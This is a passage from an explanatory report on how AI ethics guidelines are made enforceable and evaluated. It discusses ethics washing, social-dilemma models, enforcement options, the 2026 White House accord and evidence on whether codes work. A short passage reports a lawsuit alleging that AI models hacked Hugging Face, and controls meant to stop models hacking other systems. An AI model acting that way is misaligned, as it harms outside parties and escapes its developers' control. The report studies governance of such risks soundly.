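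**Recorded trade-offs** leave the decision to the people responsible and require them to publish it with their reasons. Lundgren favours this because users can decide whether to accept the choice. He concedes that it works less well when all products on the market are similar. It also works badly for job applicants, who usually can't choose which software screens them, so publication must come with a way to object.

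The hospitals could combine these methods by setting a few fixed limits, ranking principles for conflicts that come up every week, and requiring a recorded decision for the rest. Those decisions still require someone to balance the principles, but the record lets others see how they did it.

### Choices a drafter cannot avoid

Even a careful procedure contains moral choices that look technical. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the literature on governing AI and identified five such choices that anyone writing detailed guidance has to make. They wrote for defence organisations, but note that accountability matters for both weapons and recruitment software, in different forms. The last column gives one possible answer for the hospitals.

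| Choice | Considerations on each side | For the screening software |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide the system's life into stages | Too few stages leave blind spots; too many make the guideline unwieldy | Four: define the job, prepare the data, test, use |
| Whom to involve, and whether they only advise | A wider group brings more views but is harder to involve properly | Nurses, including some who were rejected, help to define "qualified" |
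| What accountability should achieve | Checks before use encourage compliance; reports afterwards inform the public | Test before use and publish a yearly report |
| Who audits, and with which measures | Insiders know more and outsiders are more impartial; numbers are easy to compare but miss the context | Staff calculate error rates; an outsider repeats the calculation and reads 30 rejected applications |
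| What to disclose | Openness exposes mistakes, but some information is sensitive | Publish results and reasons, but keep applications private |

An audit that uses only numbers would approve software with equal error rates even if its rejection letters were insulting. Blanchard and colleagues warn that relying on numbers alone is likely to produce superficial compliance. They also think guidance should specify how to prioritize between principles in concrete cases, rather than leave this to local staff.

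### Translating rules inside a company

Some of the best recent evidence on how developers react to requirements comes from a small German startup that makes AI for industrial training. Simon Jarvers was responsible for AI governance there and studied his own colleagues. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) extracted 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes comparing these with their current work, proposing actions, and placing each proposal on a chart of effort and impact.

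The requirements fell into three groups. Some matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires automatic records of what a system does, and the team wanted such records to investigate customers' complaints, so it installed one tool for both purposes. Others were already existing practice. The product told users they were dealing with AI, so the company only had to document this. The developers saw the third group, which included technical documentation and formal risk management, as paperwork for auditors, and placed it in the high-effort, low-impact corner of the chart.

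The developers took a requirement seriously when they could see how it helped users or themselves. A drafter can therefore add a sentence to each requirement saying whom it protects and how. But developers' enthusiasm is a poor guide to which requirements to keep. A rejected nurse may need the documentation that developers find tedious, because without it she can't show what the software did.

The workshop turned requirements into tasks in the company's ordinary project software, and some participants left with a better opinion of regulation. Even so, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The study covered one workshop at one small company, where an author worked, so it can't establish how common the three patterns are or how long the better opinions lasted.

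Companies can also use ready-made tools, but these are plentiful for some tasks and scarce for others. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 938 tools that the OECD had catalogued by July 2025. Most supported transparency, fairness or robustness. Far fewer dealt with explainability, digital security or the environment, and training materials were the rarest type. The catalogue included 24 trust marks, which certify that a system meets certain criteria. These mainly covered testing and monitoring finished systems, with little on design and data collection.

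The hospitals would easily find a tool to calculate error rates, but they would find less help with defining "qualified" or deciding whether to use screening software at all. Papademas and colleagues relied on the OECD's own categories and did not test whether the tools work, so a large number of fairness tools doesn't mean companies have solved the problem.

### Checklists and the idea of a gap

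The more checkable a guideline is, the more it resembles a checklist, which people can complete without thinking. Herzog and Blank want shared platforms where developers and others can work out what a principle means in their case. Blanchard and colleagues say that good guidance fails in an organisation whose culture doesn't support serious reflection.

This objection is strongest against lists of yes-or-no questions. A developer can answer "Have you considered bias?" in a second, but has to look at the results to answer "Which applicants does the software miss most often, and why do you accept this?" Brusseau's experience is also a good argument for checklists, because his team had reflected plenty and needed a form to finish. A company can review its list each year and rewrite any item that has never led to a change.

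Ruster and Davis (2025) make a more basic criticism in *The Gaps that Never Were*. They argue that it is misleading to speak of a "gap" between principles and practice and offer tools to "bridge" it, as many writers do, because this suggests that the two are separate, that work proceeds in one direction, and that neither changes. They studied three startups that were revising both their principles and their practices, and found that the two were intertwined and that the companies' values changed with time and circumstances.

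Other evidence does fit the image of a gap. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 experts at the BBC in 2023 and found a discernible gap between the principles of transparency and explainability and actual practice. The two studies are compatible, because people in a startup can rewrite their own principles, while staff in a large organisation often receive theirs from another department. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept the criticism and describe governance as continuing negotiation, yet they call their own problem the "last mile", a term from parcel delivery that also suggests movement in only one direction.

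Ruster and Davis give drafters a reason to revise their principles in light of the requirements, though they don't show that checkable requirements are a mistake. The hospitals began with "AI must treat people fairly". After calculating the error rates, they might replace it with "Qualified applicants from every group should have the same chance of an interview", which is narrower and easier to test. If rejected nurses then complain that the definition of "qualified" ignores experience gained abroad, the hospitals will have to revise the principle again.

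## Giving people and companies a reason to comply

The hospitals' new rule, that qualified applicants from every group should have the same chance of an interview, is clear enough to check. But the supplier of the screening software may agree with it and do nothing. Hagendorff considers this a weakness of ethics in general, which has no means of enforcement. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to a "bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Someone who ignores a guideline may lose some reputation or, at worst, membership of a professional body, and Hagendorff thinks these penalties are too weak to threaten anyone.

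### Ethics washing

Hagendorff argues that this weakness makes ethics attractive to companies. A company that publishes principles can suggest to legislators that it governs itself and that no new law is needed. It can also calm its critics while carrying on as before. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethical statements to look responsible or delay regulation without changing its conduct.

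Hagendorff gives the example of the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and IBM. He argues that companies can point to their membership whenever they want to stifle talk of serious regulation. He also notes that when Google called for laws on AI in 2019, its demands were vague. These examples show that companies can benefit from ethics washing, but they don't show that companies publish guidelines for that reason.

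Studies of what companies write have the same limitation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI put on its website between 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and most of those used it once, in passing. In 2024 the articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. A company that hardly ever uses the word "ethics" isn't using it to improve its image, but it could be using talk of safety that way. Counting words can't show whether it is, because ethics washing is a mismatch between what a company says and what it does.

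Critics can show such a mismatch only if the company has promised something. A public promise also gives them something to enforce, which is the best reply to the charge. Employees who object to a project have a stronger case if they can quote their employer's principles. Hagendorff accepts that companies sometimes give way, as Google did when staff protested against Maven, its AI project for the Pentagon, but he suspects Google acted partly to protect its reputation. The motive matters little to the critics, since the company changed its conduct either way.

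### Why a well-meaning firm may not comply

Even a sincere company may be unable to afford to comply alone. Suppose each of ten firms can test its products for bias at a cost of 3. Each firm that tests gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 1, for example because customers trust the whole industry more. The table shows what one firm gains or loses compared with nobody complying.

| Other firms that comply | This firm complies | This firm doesn't comply |
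|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 |

The firm is better off by 2 if it doesn't comply, whatever the others do. If all ten firms reason like this, each ends up with 0 instead of the 7 it would have had if they had all complied. Economists call this a social dilemma.

Any penalty above 2 makes compliance the better choice. With a penalty of 3, a firm that doesn't comply while the other nine do gets 9 − 3 = 6, which is less than the 7 it would get by complying. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine must be more than 8. Cheaper testing would also solve the problem, because at a cost below 1 a firm gains even if it complies alone.

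This example suggests a rough test for ethics washing. A firm that wants to comply should welcome a penalty that applies to all ten firms, since this would raise its result to 7. If it publishes principles but lobbies against every binding version of them, it probably prefers things as they are. Opposition to a single bill is much weaker evidence, because the bill may be badly written.

The figures also leave out everyone except the ten firms. A rule that protects job applicants may be worth enforcing even if it leaves the firms worse off.

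### LaCroix and Mohseni's model

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses a more detailed model to find out when people would follow AI ethics guidelines voluntarily. The model simulates 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, which could be laboratories or university departments. Each researcher has an endowment of 1 and either complies, at a cost of c, or doesn't. If the share of compliers in a group reaches a threshold, the group is safe. Otherwise, everyone in it loses a fraction m of their endowment with probability r, so the expected loss is r × m.

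| | Enough of the group complies | Too few comply |
|---|---|---|
| Complier's payoff | 1 − c | 1 − rm − c |
| Non-complier's payoff | 1 | 1 − rm |

The researchers then learn by imitation. A researcher compares their payoff with that of another chosen at random, and is more likely to copy the other's behaviour if the other's payoff is higher. With the simulation's settings, a researcher has a 73% chance of copying someone whose payoff is 0.2 higher. A few researchers also change their behaviour at random, as an experiment or by mistake.

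Compliance was more likely when it required little sacrifice, when people expected a large loss from failure, and when a group needed only a few members to comply in order to succeed. (If it needs none, nobody has a reason to comply.) Compliance was also more likely in small groups, and the size of this effect surprised LaCroix and Mohseni. Even when complying required little sacrifice, success was not guaranteed.

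People have more reason to comply in a small group because each person's choice is more likely to decide the outcome. Complying changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one complier short. Suppose half of all researchers comply, a group needs half its members to comply, and the expected loss from failure is 0.5. In a group of four, the chance that exactly one of the other three complies is 37.5%, so complying is worthwhile if a researcher loses less than 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.19, by doing so. In a group of 20, the chance that exactly nine of the other 19 comply is about 18%, so complying is worthwhile only if the researcher loses less than about 0.09.

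LaCroix and Mohseni therefore advise guideline writers to approach individual laboratories or professional bodies instead of seeking one worldwide agreement. They also recommend starting with a few modest demands, because people who would accept each of ten rules on its own may refuse all ten together. The association could follow this advice by asking groups of four or five hospitals to adopt a single rule, then letting other hospitals see the results. LaCroix and Mohseni also recommend making participation voluntary so that willing people can find each other, but they base this on general theory about cooperation, not on the simulation.

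The model isn't based on data about real researchers, and LaCroix and Mohseni present its results as tentative hypotheses. It contains no rewards or punishments, although they cite evidence that rewards work better in similar dilemmas. They also assume that people who say they will comply actually do. For example, they count a state as cooperating if it ratifies UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which was still a draft when they wrote. All 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021, but adopting it took much less effort than carrying it out. In a footnote, they acknowledge that promises that are easy to make can be dishonest, and that promises requiring some sacrifice are more believable.

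In the model, a group that fails harms only itself. This may be roughly true of a laboratory that keeps careless records, but a company that releases a dangerous AI system can harm even the customers of its most careful competitors. The advice to form small groups is therefore more useful for changing habits within a profession than for a race between companies.

LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the dangers may do less harm than understating them, since failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating unnecessarily. Guideline writers shouldn't rely on this, because readers who discover one exaggeration are likely to discount the next warning, even if it is accurate.

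### What each means of enforcement needs

**Self-certification** is the cheapest option. Lundgren's example, the CE mark, works because technical standards define what the manufacturer is declaring, and authorities can remove falsely marked products from sale. An "ethical AI" badge has no such standards or enforcement behind it. The hospitals could accept a signed form with the supplier's own error rates, as long as the form defines each rate and the hospitals recalculate some of them.

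**Liability for false promises** requires a statement that could turn out to be false and someone with the power to act if it does. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of tracking Safari users after telling them it would not. Nobody could bring such a case over "we value fairness", so companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to keep their promises vague.

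California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, but they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

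People can also sue over the harm itself, even if no one promised to prevent it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the hack of Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a law against computer misuse and that it can't defend itself by arguing that its models acted autonomously. If they win, careless testing will become more expensive for every developer.

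**Purchasing conditions** work only if the customer is large enough to matter to the supplier and willing to go elsewhere. One small clinic can't make a supplier change its software, but 40 hospitals that buy together might. Their contract could let them stop paying if the software fails the fairness test. Governments can do this on a larger scale. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum that directs US national security agencies to assure that the AI systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable. However, customers protect their own interests first, and some want what a guideline forbids. LaCroix and Mohseni give a lucrative contract for autonomous weapons as one example of a reason not to comply.

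**Outside audit** needs an auditor who has access to the system, a standard to judge it by, and enough independence to report bad news. An auditor whom the supplier chooses and pays may hesitate to do so. The hospitals could choose the auditor themselves and add the fee to the price of the software. They should also agree in advance what happens after a bad report, because auditors usually can't make anyone correct the faults they find.

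**Professional sanctions** are only effective where people need a licence to practise. They could work for the hospitals' radiologists and nurses, but hardly for the supplier's programmers, who don't need one.

**Law** can bind companies that would never volunteer, so it comes closest to the penalty in the example of the ten firms. The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for using AI in ways that the AI Act bans. But a law needs precise wording and an authority with enough staff to find offenders. It can also take years, as it did for the EU to get from its guidelines to the Act. The hospitals can't wait that long, so their best choice is probably a purchasing condition with an audit attached.

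### Who can object inside a company

A penalty for the company doesn't automatically affect the person who decides whether to release a product. Hagendorff observes that companies neither teach their engineers ethics systematically nor give them the power to raise concerns, and that when speed matters most, skipping ethical questions is easiest. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* gives five causes of weak impact that help explain what goes wrong when one engineer objects. The table applies them to an engineer at the hospitals' supplier who thinks the screening software is unfair.

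| Cause | What happens to her objection | What the supplier could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines are abstract | She can't prove that the software breaks a rule | Requirements with a number or a document to check |
| Values are hard to choose between | Her manager replies that her test would invade applicants' privacy | A named person who settles such conflicts in writing within a week |
| Success is hard to measure | The release has a date, while the harm has no figure | Hours for testing, set aside before anyone fixes the date |
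| Many teams share the work | Each team tells her that another one is responsible | One person who answers for the whole system and can stop its release |
| Nobody inside argues for ethics or answers for it | She risks her career, and her manager risks nothing by ignoring her | A way to go over her manager's head, and protection if she uses it |

Guidelines have neglected whistleblower protection. Only two of the 21 that Hagendorff reviewed discuss it. California's act now forbids large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

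Even when staff are protected for raising concerns, managers can ignore them. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, but executives pushed for faster testing. An objection needs to have a consequence, such as delaying the release until a senior manager outside the product team has answered it.

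### Google drops a pledge

In 2018 Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. The promise seems to have had some effect. Later that year Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the certifications it needed.

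In February 2025 Google removed the whole list, including a pledge about surveillance. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the new principles by pointing to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development. Firms in a social dilemma reason this way, because restraint is a bigger disadvantage when competitors don't share it. Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. The pledge had been in place for nearly seven years, but Google's leaders could drop it whenever they wanted. A customer with the same promise in its contract could have held Google to it until the contract ended.

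### OpenAI delays its share sale

OpenAI, by contrast, put a limit on itself in 2026. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A public sale can raise a great deal of money, so the promise looks costly, which makes it more believable. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would make the delay much less costly.

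The promise barely binds OpenAI. Outsiders can't check whether a company is "confident", so OpenAI decides for itself when it has met the condition. The delay also applies to shares, not products, and on September 29 the company presented new products designed to make AI more capable and independent. A promise to hold back any model that fails a published safety test would have constrained the company more.

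### Six companies sign an accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment about the most capable AI models. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

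1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

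The accord gives safety staff and auditors a way to reach the board, which addresses several of the obstacles inside companies. It also goes further than some companies' earlier policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists at least two safety frameworks that don't mention internal or external audits, and at least three companies for which the institute found no published framework.

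The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The text leaves open the possibility that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both described it as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. His claim is probably too strong, because large customers can also insist on safer systems, but the accord provides none of the three measures he lists.

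The conditions for cooperation are better than in most voluntary schemes. Only six companies are involved, they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and recent incidents have made the danger obvious to all of them. But Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign, so the signatories still face competitors that have not accepted the same burdens.

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, and later from eight more. Some of these commitments called for outside oversight, but as Fortune (2023) noted, they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies kept their commitments very unevenly.

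The new accord has since become more specific. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies, which are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that control standards and board reviews have dates in January. Outsiders will soon be able to ask each company who its auditor is. They may find it much harder to learn what the auditor discovered because, under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. A company that misses the deadline will have broken a clear promise, but the accord gives nobody the power to fine it.

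## Finding out whether the guideline changes anything

If all six companies in the White House accord hire their auditors on time, that won't show whether their AI is any safer. Publishers of guidelines have the same problem because they can easily count downloads and training sessions but not better decisions.

### Four separate questions

Staff may know a guideline and ignore it, or follow it without helping anyone. Evaluators should therefore ask four questions, each of which needs its own kind of study.

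| Question | A study that can answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know the guideline? | An unannounced test for a random sample of staff, with a case to solve | Whether they act on it |
| Do they decide differently? | An experiment that gives the guideline to randomly chosen people and compares their work with other people's | Whether the effect lasts, and whether managers allow it |
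| Does the organisation do what it promised? | An outsider's check of records, before and after | Whether it would have done so anyway |
| Are the affected people better off? | A comparison of results for those people in places that adopt the guideline early and late, in an order drawn by lot | Which part of the guideline helped |

The keenest teams usually adopt a guideline first, and they might have done better than other teams even without it. If a lottery decides which teams get the guideline, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

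### The ACM experiment

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment that both Munn and Hagendorff cite against guidelines. The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They all imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM's code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.

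Everyone then read 11 vignettes, which are short descriptions of a dilemma, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one vignette, they could copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Seven of the vignettes came from questions that developers had posted online and four from an earlier study of company codes.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it (38%).

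The result is weaker evidence against codes than it seems, because the groups were small. Suppose about half of the professionals choose a certain action. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, which measures how much it varies by chance, is then:

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 2.8 × 9.8 = 27 percentage points. For the comparison between groups of 29 and 34 students, it is about 35 points. The researchers also corrected for testing 11 vignettes, as they should, which makes a difference even harder to detect.

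A code that changed the decisions of ten developers in every hundred would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably not have detected it. Detecting an effect of that size reliably takes about 390 people per group. In the Volkswagen vignette, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24 in the share of professionals willing to cheat.

McNamara and colleagues concluded only that they found no evidence of an effect. Hagendorff inferred from this that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", but the experiment cannot establish that.

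The design had other limits. The control group also read a one-sentence appeal to strong ethical standards, which may have made people more careful even without the code. Some vignettes left little room for improvement, since 59 of the 63 students would have stayed late rather than take the data home. Participants also reported what they intended to do in an invented company after a single reading, with no training, colleagues or penalties. But giving the right answer in a questionnaire is easier than doing the right thing at work, so a code with a very large effect should have made a visible difference in this experiment.

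The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many people know about the code. The ACM has had one since 1972, but only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students knew it existed.

The most interesting result concerned the Volkswagen scandal rather than the code of ethics. Of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards, none had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Chance alone would produce such a large difference only about once in 77 experiments. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they connected their own choices with well-known cases. However, the students were not randomly assigned to know the story. Those who follow the news may be more cautious in general, or may have recognised the case and given the approved answer. A drafter could easily add a real case to each requirement and test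 whether it helps by giving that version to a random half of the readers.

### Experiments with real work

Two later studies looked at what developers did rather than what they said they would do. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application. About 80% were in a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The engineers applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real test results the researchers knew. The researchers also compared the predictions for applicants who were identical except for gender.

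The study randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. The first group received data from a skewed sample of people, the kind employers often have, and the second received representative data. The third received the skewed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, along with a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

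The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors vary less rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Detailed advice that readers can't apply may therefore be worse than a single sentence, so a drafter should test a one-sentence version before publishing 20 pages.

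Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with representative data produced less biased programs, partly because they worked longer on them. A rule about bias should therefore also address whoever chooses the data, who may not be the programmer.

The experiment also tested an assumption behind the common demand for diverse development teams, that women and members of minorities write less biased programs. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence for this. But two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy.

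This is better evidence than the ACM experiment because the researchers examined finished programs. But it concerns one short task, and a reminder in a homework assignment differs from an employer's guideline.

In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) tried out RESOLVEDD, a method from business ethics, with people developing a system. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they had no motivation of their own to use the method. This is mildly encouraging for employers who make a guideline compulsory, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems treated anyone better.

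### Company codes and medical checklists

Researchers have studied company codes of ethics for much longer than they have studied AI guidelines. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, a 2008 review by Kaptein and Schwartz, found 79 studies with conflicting results. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

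The results depend partly on how researchers studied the question. In 61% of the studies they asked people for their impressions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. For example, 91% of managers in one survey were satisfied with their company's code. Experiments with students tended to give less favourable results, perhaps because students usually made their decisions immediately after reading a code, before following it could become a habit. Only four studies used more or less objective data, such as lawsuits or the extent of misconduct.

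Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands is one of the best examples. Six months after it introduced a code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%, and staff reported a clearer and more open culture. Vehicle damage is a good indicator because the airport already recorded it and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. But the published summary mentions no comparison with another airport, so better training or milder weather might explain some of the fall. Kaptein, who co-wrote the original study, has also helped more than 40 companies develop their codes.

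Kaptein and Schwartz also describe an experiment in which a boss asks an employee to sign a report with a serious error and destroy the correct figures. Some participants learned that the company's code protected anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. Their decisions differed from the others' by only 3%. The original researchers concluded that codes are not really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz think the experiment shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. Either way, the lesson for a drafter is that employees will probably follow a manager who contradicts the guideline.

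Later research puts more emphasis on what a company does with its code. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found that merely having a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour people observed at work. Adding the code's content, how much and how well it was communicated, and the support of senior and local managers raised the share explained to 32%. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that combines the results of earlier studies, reports a significant positive effect of codes and of support such as enforcement. The analysis Mittelstadt cites was less favourable to codes, but enforcement is important in both.

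Even when researchers find good codes and good conduct together, the codes may not be the cause. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Quality matters* (2025) reports that, among large British companies, only high-quality codes were associated with more favourable employee views of leadership, culture and pay. Well-run companies may be more likely to have both good codes and satisfied staff. The institute promotes business ethics, so it has an interest in the result.

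Medicine has a closer parallel in its reporting guidelines, which list what researchers must include when they publish a study. The best known is CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials that appeared in 1996. Its effect is fairly easy to measure because anyone can compare an article with the list. In 2012 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 50 evaluations of CONSORT. Journals that endorsed the checklist published more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals chose whether to endorse it, and better journals may have been more likely to do so, which could explain some of the differences.

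CONSORT has two advantages that most AI guidelines lack: it lists the specific information an article should include, and an editor can refuse an article that omits it. These comparisons show that authors reported more of the items on the checklist, but they don't show whether patients recovered faster, because a complete report can still describe a bad treatment.

### Scoring the White House commitments

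The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are a good test of whether organisations do what they promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worded as an excerpt from the original text. Two researchers separately scored every company on each indicator, giving one point if the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 contained sufficient evidence and none if they didn't. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say when a company has done enough to "protect children".

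The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had only had about five months. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17% in the study's summary but 23% in its detailed results, because Palantir has full marks there instead of none. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

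The researchers scored public disclosure, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that the companies broke almost half of their promises. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its weights well but keep quiet about it for security reasons. Points could also be too easy to earn. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such products received full points. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

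The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they might have done so anyway because customers want to know. To estimate the commitments' effect, researchers would have to score the companies before and after they signed, then compare the change with the change at similar companies that never signed.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations, which also apply to guidelines:

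- Be precise. A commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the company has reached it.
- Address the right companies. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. Commitments should suit either an individual company or its role in the supply chain.
- Let the public check. Companies could, for example, report six months after signing what they have done about each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

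Their last recommendation is the most useful for an evaluation because companies that follow it separate new conduct from old. It would be even better if the companies recorded their practices before signing, since people easily misremember how things used to be.

### What 161 studies of industry practice found

Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review, which gives the broadest view of how companies work with guidelines and similar tools, found that awareness of AI ethics has clearly grown. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often described developers who didn't consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work, while developers in more recent studies usually do. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said people now took AI ethics more seriously. Some of this awareness comes from guidelines, since Australian practitioners mentioned their government's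 AI Ethics Principles as an influence.

Many companies now also have specialised jobs, internal audits and compulsory checklists, whereas earlier efforts mostly depended on individual enthusiasts. Practitioners said a Google guidebook had helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. This is one of the few cases in which users of a guideline could say what it had changed.

Of the 161 studies, more than 120 report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give ethical work a lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 report that the guidance or tools were too abstract for real projects. Some practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting information about sex, which often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex. Others calculated all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then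 chose ones that made their model look fair.

These findings mostly concern whether people know about AI ethics and what they say their companies do. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two on controlled experiments, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone was better off. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The review covers publications up to August 2025, and few deal with generative AI.

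Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft publishes AI principles and makes fairness tools. All nine had also written studies of the kind they reviewed. This is a reason for some caution about their favourable findings, though they criticise companies at length for giving ethical work too little time, money and staff. They recommend following teams for longer and testing tools in ordinary work, and a publisher should do the same with a new guideline.

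### An evaluation plan for the hospitals

Suppose the association of 40 hospitals issues a guideline for the software that sorts scans by urgency. The guideline requires radiologists to judge a random sample of scans before seeing the software's ranking, and hospitals to tell patients in writing that they use the software. The association should write the evaluation plan before publishing the guideline. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose the measures that look best once the results are in.

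From January to March 2027, the hospitals record their current practice as a baseline, without changing anything. Six now notify patients, and the association expects 14 to do so by the end of 2028 even without a guideline. The hospitals record for three months rather than one day so that an unusual week distorts the data less.

**Indicators.** The association derives an indicator for each question from the requirements and decides in advance how it will respond to a poor result.

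| Question | Indicator | Response to a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Do radiologists know the guideline? | Share of 100 randomly chosen radiologists who solve an unannounced case correctly | Improve the wording or the training |
| Do they decide differently? | Share of sampled scans they judge before opening the ranking, according to the software's log | Find out whether the obstacle is time, habit or a manager |
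| Do the hospitals keep their promise? | Number of hospitals that notify patients in writing | Take the matter to the hospitals' directors |
| Are patients better off? | Share of urgent scans that a radiologist reads within an hour | Change the requirement itself |

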